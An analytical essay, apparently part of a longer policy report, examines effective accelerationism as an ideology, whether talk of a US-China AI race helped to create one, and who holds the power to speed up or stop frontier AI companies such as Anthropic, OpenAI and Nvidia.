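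Land contrasts this process with a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to cancel any drift away from a target. Capital grows by positive feedback, which amplifies changes. This makes it hard to argue that capital steers AI, because a process that only amplifies changes has no target to return to. Left-wing accelerationists have a different objection. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who published a manifesto in 2013, thought capitalism holds technology back and that a political movement could put it to better use.

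Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more cheerful descendant of Land's view. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it began with a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases the movement on physics. In its account, matter rearranges itself to capture energy, life arose in this way, and the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns more of it into entropy, so people should help the process along. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* also quotes Jezos as calling it "overly restrictive" to stay anchored to the human form.

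The exponential law in this area of physics compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is in reverse. If kT is the typical energy of random molecular motion, a sequence of molecular steps that releases 10kT of heat is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the same steps in reverse. This helps explain why smoke does not turn back into wood, but it does not make a future with many data centres more likely than one with few. Critics also point out that thermodynamics determines which way a reaction can go, but not how fast. Coal can lie underground for 300 million years even though burning it would release energy. Even if physics did guarantee faster growth, it would not follow that growth is good.

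Other writers have compared capital to living things. SOAS's *The Ricardian Machine, (Alien) Life, and the Rift Between* (2026) discusses a book by Clair Quentin that describes capital in thermodynamic terms, and finds the result strikingly similar to life. But this similarity doesn't show that capital can plan, since nobody expects some living things, such as mould, to have a plan.

### Effective accelerationism on the three tests

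Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a convenient ideology to test because it has a known founder, a written doctrine and a clear aim. On Dennett's test, we suppose that e/acc is an agent that wants faster AI and predict that it will oppose pauses, ridicule people who warn of disaster and look for another route when a law blocks one. Most of these predictions would probably be correct. But anyone who knows that e/acc's supporters want faster AI could make the same predictions without treating the ideology as an agent. Unlike Alder's board, e/acc has no voting rule that could turn its supporters' opinions into a decision that most of them oppose.

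The e/acc doctrine includes a description of the world and an aim, which may seem to be the representations and goals that List's test requires, but these change only if somebody rewrites the manifesto. The movement has no vote or office with the authority to do so. If half its supporters rejected the argument from thermodynamics, nothing would settle whether that argument was still part of e/acc. A church with a pope or a party with a congress can settle such questions, but in those cases the agent is the organisation rather than the doctrine.

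Under the causal test, the mix of slogans in circulation adapts to consequences, as an agent's behaviour would, but only to consequences for sharing. Suppose that ridiculing cautious people leads to stricter AI laws. Supporters who notice this may stop, but if ridicule gets the most shares, it will keep spreading on social media however many laws it provokes. If the platforms then begin to promote calm posts, calm versions of the doctrine will multiply instead. If the mix of slogans has anything like a goal, it is to be shared, which may conflict with the goal of faster AI.

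### Four things an ideology might be

| An ideology might be | Evidence that would favour this |
|---|---|
| An agent | Believers correct course together towards its aim, in ways that their own views and contacts do not explain |
| A selected pattern | The versions that spread best win, even when they harm the believers or the stated aim |
| A device for coordinating people | People adopt it because others do, and drop it when others do |
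| A label for what people already want | The doctrine gives way whenever it conflicts with believers' interests |

There is no good evidence of the first kind for any AI ideology. It would be striking if a new law blocked one way of speeding up AI and an ideology's supporters, with no contact or common leader, divided up the work of finding another, each doing what the others had left undone.

The best evidence for a selected pattern would be a doctrine that changed in ways that helped it survive but harmed its believers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, come fairly close. The rule left them without descendants, yet the sect lasted for more than two centuries by winning converts and taking in orphans. But the rule did not change to help the sect survive, and it probably contributed to the decline that left only a handful of members. In AI, one might look for companies that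 ruined themselves by cutting corners, followed by a new version of accelerationism that praised their ruin as a noble sacrifice and recruited better than the old one. Successionism does its believers very little harm at the moment, and by Kulveit's account it makes them feel better, but it could become an even better example because they would be among the people whom AI replaced.

Effective accelerationism fits the idea of a coordinating device fairly well. Technology investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast page describes it as a "cultural counterforce" that its founder started against people who sow distrust of technology. Supporters added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter, which helped strangers recognise allies. If many of them removed the tag when it went out of fashion but kept the same opinions about AI, that would suggest it had mainly been a way to signal allegiance. If their opinions changed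 too, the doctrine had probably influenced what they thought about AI.

The label theory also has some support. Mother Jones quotes Jezos's advice to invest in inspiring start-ups instead of giving to charity, and Andreessen's opinion that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so the firm was already doing what the doctrine recommends. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan is just as suspicious of AI companies that warn about their own technology, because the warnings make them seem indispensable. O'Sullivan argues that they forget these concerns when money is at stake, and cites the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. O'Sullivan says many of those employees had joined to save humanity. But some may have sincerely believed that Altman was the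 best person to lead that effort, so their threat doesn't show that they put money first.

Beliefs that go against people's own interests are harder to explain as labels. The AI company employees who petitioned for a way to slow AI down were asking for something that could make their own shares less valuable. But signing required little sacrifice, and it would be more informative to see whether they still supported a slowdown once it had begun to reduce their pay.

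## Did talk of an AI race help to create one?

Far more people believe that the United States and China are racing to build powerful AI than support effective accelerationism, including senators and generals who have never read an accelerationist manifesto. They may believe it because it is true. But race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one rival will win, could also help create that race. A government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to speed up, and if it does, the rival has a reason to speed up too.

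### How the talk began

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That September, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, but people seldom quote that part. By 2019 the idea that the leader in AI would rule the world was commonplace in national capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank CNAS.

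Journalists were already describing AI as a race before either statement. *Mainframes*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. CSET also counted rivalry between companies and contests for talent, so the peak doesn't mean that Americans already feared China. Most of the articles used the idea of competition to explain events, but a growing share used it to argue for a change. The Americans who argued this way came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

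Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows some of these people. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his own organisation would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was questioned by the Senate over a scandal involving users' data, and warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

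In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, citing mainly military reasons. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, traces the key work on these restrictions to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for Schmidt's commission and earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. After ChatGPT came out that November, some in the administration became convinced that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it lasting dominance.

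On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on safety. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step almost as well as the best American model. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved that the president was right to revoke the order. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision that had already been made. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

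### What the lobbying achieved

Transformer has a stake in this history because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that Transformer says influenced Biden's chip policy. The article discloses this. It also makes at least one mistake. It lists trained models among the things Biden restricted in October 2022, but the administration did not try to control those until January 2025.

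Other writers confirm the main claim, that companies have used fear of China to ask for what they want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes what developers told the government as it prepared the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also wrote of competition with other countries. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how opponents used the race argument against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability.

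The companies agree much less about what beating China requires.

| Who | What they have said the US should do to stay ahead of China |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military | Spend more on military AI |
| Anthropic | Restrict chip sales to China more tightly |
| Nvidia | Sell American technology to the world |
| OpenAI | Build data centres faster and let developers train on copyrighted work |
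| Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI | Reject a Californian bill requiring safety tests |

Each proposal suits the company that makes it. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them. Some of these executives surely believe what they say, but people use the premise of a race to argue both for selling chips and for withholding them, so it can't have determined the policy by itself. The interests and assumptions that people add to it must explain much of the policy. Biden's officials thought AGI might be close, so they tried to keep China from reaching it. Several of Trump's advisers doubted this, and took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology.

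Appeals to competition with China have had mixed results in AI policy, though Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. California's governor did veto the safety bill in 2024, but in his veto message he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, although lobbyists had said the ban was vital to the race with China.

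The lobbyists had more success in May 2026. Officials had spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let developers volunteer their most advanced models for security tests up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, but Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), in Fortune, reported that he told reporters "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, David Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had telephoned him to object. Musk later denied this.

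If those accounts are right, a few phone calls made a large difference to the order. It is harder to tell how much the idea of a race mattered. Politico reported that Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary tests would turn into licensing and slow down releases, which is a separate concern from the race with China. Competition with China may have made this warning persuasive, or it may merely have been the reason that sounded best in public. Race talk had not won over Trump's own voters. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to test models before release.

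### How a belief could make itself true

In 2017 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race carried risks separate from those of a real race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they feared that either the talk or a real race could tempt developers to neglect safety, or could make conflict between countries more likely. They also thought the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's plan and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers.

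Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. On this account, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American, while the Chinese government wants something else from AI. The danger is that the story will lead China to start racing.

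In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how talk of an AI race might help to create one. When one country invests faster to protect itself, the other sees a threat and does the same. The first then takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

An example with invented numbers shows how the error can arise. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is racing for superintelligence, and then learn that it is building a huge chip factory. A China that was racing would build one with probability 90%, and a China that only wanted chips for phones and cars would do so with probability 30%. The factory should raise the officials' estimate to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21), or 56%. But if US export controls have already cut off China's supply of advanced chips, even a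 China with no interest in superintelligence would probably build the factory, say with probability 80%, and the estimate should rise only to 33%. Officials who forget the effect of the export controls will conclude that China is probably racing. In the stag hunt between Alder and Birch, that mistake would be enough to make Alder race.

The chip controls are the best candidate for such a loop. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each provoke more of the other. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. However, actions drive this loop more than talk does. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips needs another source whether or not anyone in Washington talks of a race. The talk matters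 here to the extent that it helped produce the controls, which the US might have imposed anyway to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons.

Words can have a more direct effect on arguments inside a country. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Something similar happens in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington to call for cooperation, a lobbyist from a Meta-funded group accused American lawmakers who want more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. These are anecdotes, but they fit the theory well, since the people who lose influence are those who might have stopped the loop.

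The AI Now Institute adds a cause that does not depend on China's response. Once a government accepts that its AI companies are vital to national security, it starts to subsidise them, buy from them and remove obstacles to their data centres. The companies become too strategically important to be allowed to fail, so investment continues at the pace of a race even if the rival country is moving slowly.

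The critics' two claims, that the race is a fiction and that talk of it helps to create one, are compatible only if the first describes the present and the second warns about the future. If China's government is still not racing to superintelligence, nine years of race talk have failed to make it do so, and if it has started, the race is no longer a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents the claims in this compatible form. It says that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence and urges the United States not to provoke one. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that American hawks usually answer that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American talk has little effect on whether Beijing races.

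### What studies of the talk have found

Researchers have studied the language of AI policy more often than the effects of that language. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares one text from each of three camps. The first is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The second is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which represents accelerationists. The third is the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, which represents critics of AI's present harms. The paper examines the future each text advocates, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much power people have to change course.

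The texts disagree almost completely on the first three questions. On the fourth, Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt their camp's remedy. MIRI wants an international "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to have power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev then looked for similar assumptions in government policy and found the accelerationist one in Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which treats AI as a strategic contest and regulation as a possible obstacle to American leadership.

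This uses the word "deterministic" very loosely. MIRI predicts disaster if nobody acts and asks governments to act, which is no more fatalistic than a doctor's warning about smoking. Three texts are also a small sample, and similar wording in a manifesto and an order doesn't show that one influenced the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

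They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach think such promises become hard to abandon, because investments need returns and voters expect results. The similarity between the four governments is hard to blame on Silicon Valley's lobbyists, who had much less influence in Beijing or Berlin.

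*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed a series of US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. One assumption that ran through them was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that advances the country's values and interests. China figured in the hearings both as a rival that might overtake a heavily regulated America and as an example of a state that regulates too heavily. Warnings about China could therefore appeal to senators from both parties for different reasons.

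None of these studies measures how race framing affects a decision, but a fairly cheap experiment could. Researchers could ask several hundred congressional staff to assess the same safety bill, and attach a paragraph about China's progress to a random half of the copies. If the paragraph reduced support, and reduced it just as much when it contained no new facts, the framing itself would be the cause.

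### People can run without being in a race

Arbel and Tokson make the more basic objection that "race" is the wrong word for a contest without a finishing line. The space race could end with a Moon landing. In AI, the leader's discoveries soon spread to its competitors, so a leader that speeds up can speed them up too. Google published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to do better by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later.

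Rivals can also train their models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Austrian institute oiip finds in *The Great AI Game* that open models regularly catch up with the most advanced ones within months.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. The Netherlands has led for years in the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, because both depend on expensive factories and know-how that nobody has written down. AI needs factories too, but its ideas spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. This argument is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself. In 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use its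 model Mythos, which makes distillation harder, though rivals still learned from the announcement what was possible.

A short lead could also be enough if the leader can do something irreversible with it. A Lowy Institute essay predicts that Chinese developers will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, unless the advantage is immediately decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI that improves itself faster and faster would give the leader a lasting advantage, because returns usually diminish and electricity and hardware would become bottlenecks. If they are wrong, a four-month lead could matter more than any previous lead in technology.

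In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) objects that several groups building AI as fast as they can doesn't establish that going fast is in their interest. Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and anyone who wanted a prize would play something else. Grace also compares the groups building AI to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy's horse holds treasure, when nobody knows yet whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

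The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and to dismiss agreements because the other side is bound to keep competing. Both arguments depend on the prize being real. But the competitors disagree about that, and someone who is fairly sure it is real will find the image charming and keep competing. Grace's argument is also less reassuring than it first seems, because if the other city's soldiers would come for you too, that city's mistake about the prize is as dangerous to you as a real race would be.

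### The case that the rivalry came first

Many people think talk of an AI race simply describes a real one. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. They would have that motive even if nobody called the competition a race. Governments wanted steam engines and radar without needing such talk to persuade them, and China published its 2017 AI plan before American companies had said much about a Chinese threat.

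Race talk also appears in China. A Chinese commentary that Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* presents in English describes AI as "a contest between the national powers" behind the companies. One commentary doesn't establish a policy, but it is an exception to the pattern Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, in which people promote the stronger race stories almost exclusively in the West.

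American and Chinese AI companies are clearly competing for customers. Chinese models follow closely behind the American ones, and because many of them are open, they have won customers abroad, including some American technology companies, according to the Lowy Institute essay. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, attributes the Chinese developers' progress partly to substantial help from the Communist Party. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April hearing at which the chair of a House committee on China said that the smuggling of advanced chips was pervasive.

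These facts are real, but they are evidence of a hard-fought market, in which a company can compete without planning or hoping to reach superintelligence first. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI. The strongest version of the race story requires a rival that is close behind and pursuing the same goal, and there is much better evidence that the rival is close than that it shares the goal.

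### The missile gap and the German bomb

Governments have raced against exaggerated rivals before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets probably had four, and the United States had more.

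The correction came early enough to matter, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it. Belief in an imaginary gap had helped lead to a real race, which continued after the belief was corrected. But that belief was not the only cause. The US Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 missiles for its own reasons, and the Soviets had just been forced to back down over Cuba. Khrushchev's boasts also show that a weaker rival may encourage others to exaggerate its strength. A Chinese executive who announces a plan for superintelligence to impress investors could have the same effect in Washington.

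The fear of a German atomic bomb was better founded. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the United States later built one in an enormous secret effort, the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when investigators seized scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

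The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. That fear was reasonable when the work began, but he resigned when he learned that Germany would not build one. Almost everyone else stayed, although the original fear no longer applied. By then the project had its own staff, factories and momentum, and the bomb could still be used in the war with Japan.

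AI differs from both cases in what each side can learn about the other. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so Americans can measure how good they are, which nobody could do with the German project. But Americans could settle the question of the missile gap by counting launchers in satellite photographs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and no photograph could show what Beijing intends to do with its computers. A mistaken belief about China's aims could therefore last much longer than belief in the missile gap did.

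### How much of the race is due to talk

Fear of China probably explains little of the competition between American developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, researchers and investors who would be there even if China had no AI industry. The companies have used talk of a race as an excuse, and it may have helped them get cheaper electricity and friendlier regulators, but they would still want to launch before one another if Washington stopped talking about a race.

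Race talk has probably had more influence on American policy. Fear of losing to China contributed to the chip controls, the Action Plan and the postponed order, although each also had supporters with other motives. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that this influence has limits. Race talk seems to work best where a few people decide quickly and lobbyists can easily reach them, and less well where many legislators have to defend their votes at home.

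There is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing the American one to superintelligence, so talk of such a race cannot yet have done much to create one, though it still could. The clearest warning sign would be a decision in Beijing to gather the country's scattered computing power into a single state project to build AGI, which Transformer found no sign of. Such a decision would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning if it came soon after new American controls or threats and Chinese officials gave those as their reason. It would support the hawks' case if it followed a technical breakthrough during a period of calm between the two countries.

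## Who has the power to speed up or stop a frontier AI company?

American AI companies would probably race one another even if nobody in Washington worried about China, so much depends on who can make a single developer speed up, wait or stop. Different people hold these powers, and some powers take effect much faster than others.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it works | A recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
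| Votes and board seats | Founders, trustees or a charity, depending on the company | A board can dismiss a chief executive in a day | OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 |
| Money | Investors, lenders and customers | Slowly, if the company has large reserves | Anthropic sold about $94 billion of shares in November 2026 |
| Chips | Chip designers, cloud companies and governments that control exports | Over months, because a developer keeps the chips it has | US export controls, since October 2022 |
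| Staff | Researchers and engineers, if most of them act together | Within days | OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back in November 2023 |
| Law | Regulators, courts, legislatures and attorneys general | Days for an emergency court order, years for a new law | California set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 |

### Votes and boards

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, buyers got a stake in its profits but almost no say in its decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a single Class T share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the right to elect and remove most of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders split the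 remaining 49.9%. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The founders' share decides who fills the other three.

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the new share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and can do so without losing any say over the share. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share, and it disappears only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

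A majority of the founders must agree on how to cast the special share's votes. Otherwise, those votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes. For example, if three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one is undecided, while 60% of ordinary votes are in favour, then 60% of the special share's votes also count in favour and the merger passes.

The trust's share of the board has grown. Under the original design, the trust chose one of five directors, rising later to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors,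 who supervise the people who decide what to train. Aghion and Tirole would expect such a body to have little real authority unless it had its own sources of information. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the trust a gamble on the trustees' character and noted that the founders had helped pick the first trustees. He also found no explicit rule in the filing requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

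Other frontier developers divide power differently.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Main check on the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four and the founders' share three | A board with a majority chosen by the trust |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes | Alphabet's management and board |
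| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk | None inside the company that Musk could not replace |

SpaceX is the simplest case. Musk is its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and was due to control more than 82% of the votes after its June 2026 listing, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). His shares with ten votes each are enough to elect a majority of the board, and his combined votes elect the rest, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October, the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk also runs, formed special committees to explore a merger. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, expects a merger to dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's. A committee can negotiate better terms for the other shareholders, but those shareholders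 could not outvote him.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares in the parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each. They no longer manage Alphabet, so its executives decide most questions about AI, but those executives could not pursue a plan for long if both founders opposed it.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do it. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them in its documents to view their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

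Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The directors instead appointed their second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

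It probably took both the investors and the staff to bring Altman back. Investors could not outvote the directors, and an employee who threatens to resign usually risks losing their job if colleagues back down. Microsoft removed most of that risk. According to the employees' letter, it had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. It also already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

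An independent review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that a breakdown in trust, rather than worries about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors had kept their formal control throughout, but it did not let them make 700 other employees work for the replacement.

This was a single case, and the directors made it harder for themselves by telling staff very little about their reasons. Boards sometimes win such fights, as Apple's did against Steve Jobs in 1985. But no company had offered all of Apple's engineers jobs where they could continue their work the following week.

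### OpenAI's new rules

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but can appoint and remove every director. This power comes from a separate class of stock, so the Foundation could sell its 26% and still choose the board, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

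Formally, this is much the same power that failed in 2023. A narrower but more important change is an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power may be easier to use than the right to dismiss Altman, because a two-month delay gives employees far less reason to leave than the loss of their leader.

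The committee is only partly independent. Stokel-Walker reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and that Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch about runaway competition, joined that board in September 2026. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board. But many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Normally, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone standing in for him decides whether it is safe to release. Aprill adds that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well it is governed.

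OpenAI filed for its own stock market listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Bracy's coalition of non-profits wants regulators to delay the listing until OpenAI explains to investors what the foundation could do to them. A committee that halted a profitable model after the listing would face angry shareholders, though they could not vote to remove the committee.

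### Money pushes harder than it pulls

In principle, investors can stop a developer by refusing to fund it, but a refusal would not affect Anthropic for a long time. Mowshowitz finds that it had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, with nearly all of the proceeds going to the company. Together, the remaining cash and the sale proceeds come to more than $220 billion before fees.

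Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the larger figure is almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company is counting on growth, which is not foolish when revenue has just risen 45% in three months. But the computers it has committed to pay for are only worth the money if its products keep improving. The founders could order a year's pause without shareholders' permission, and the company's cash would cover it for a while, but most of the bills would still fall due.

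### Chips and the return of Jensen Huang

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his private life, including a relationship with someone suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. On Sunday 22 November 2026, President Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. The next day, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

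The timing is weak evidence for Trump's claim that he deserved credit for the reinstatement. The directors had already been meeting with Huang and might have voted the same way without Trump's post. The government's private advice probably mattered more. According to Nvidia, senior officials gave the board information that made it confident there was no national security risk. Few boards would have reinstated a chief executive under such suspicion if those officials had advised against it, so the government had something close to a veto over the appointment, although it had no seat on the board.

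The power to choose who runs Nvidia gives little control over who gets its chips. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Nvidia also could not halt the whole industry, because Google designs its own AI chips and Anthropic rents computers that use Google's and Amazon's chips.

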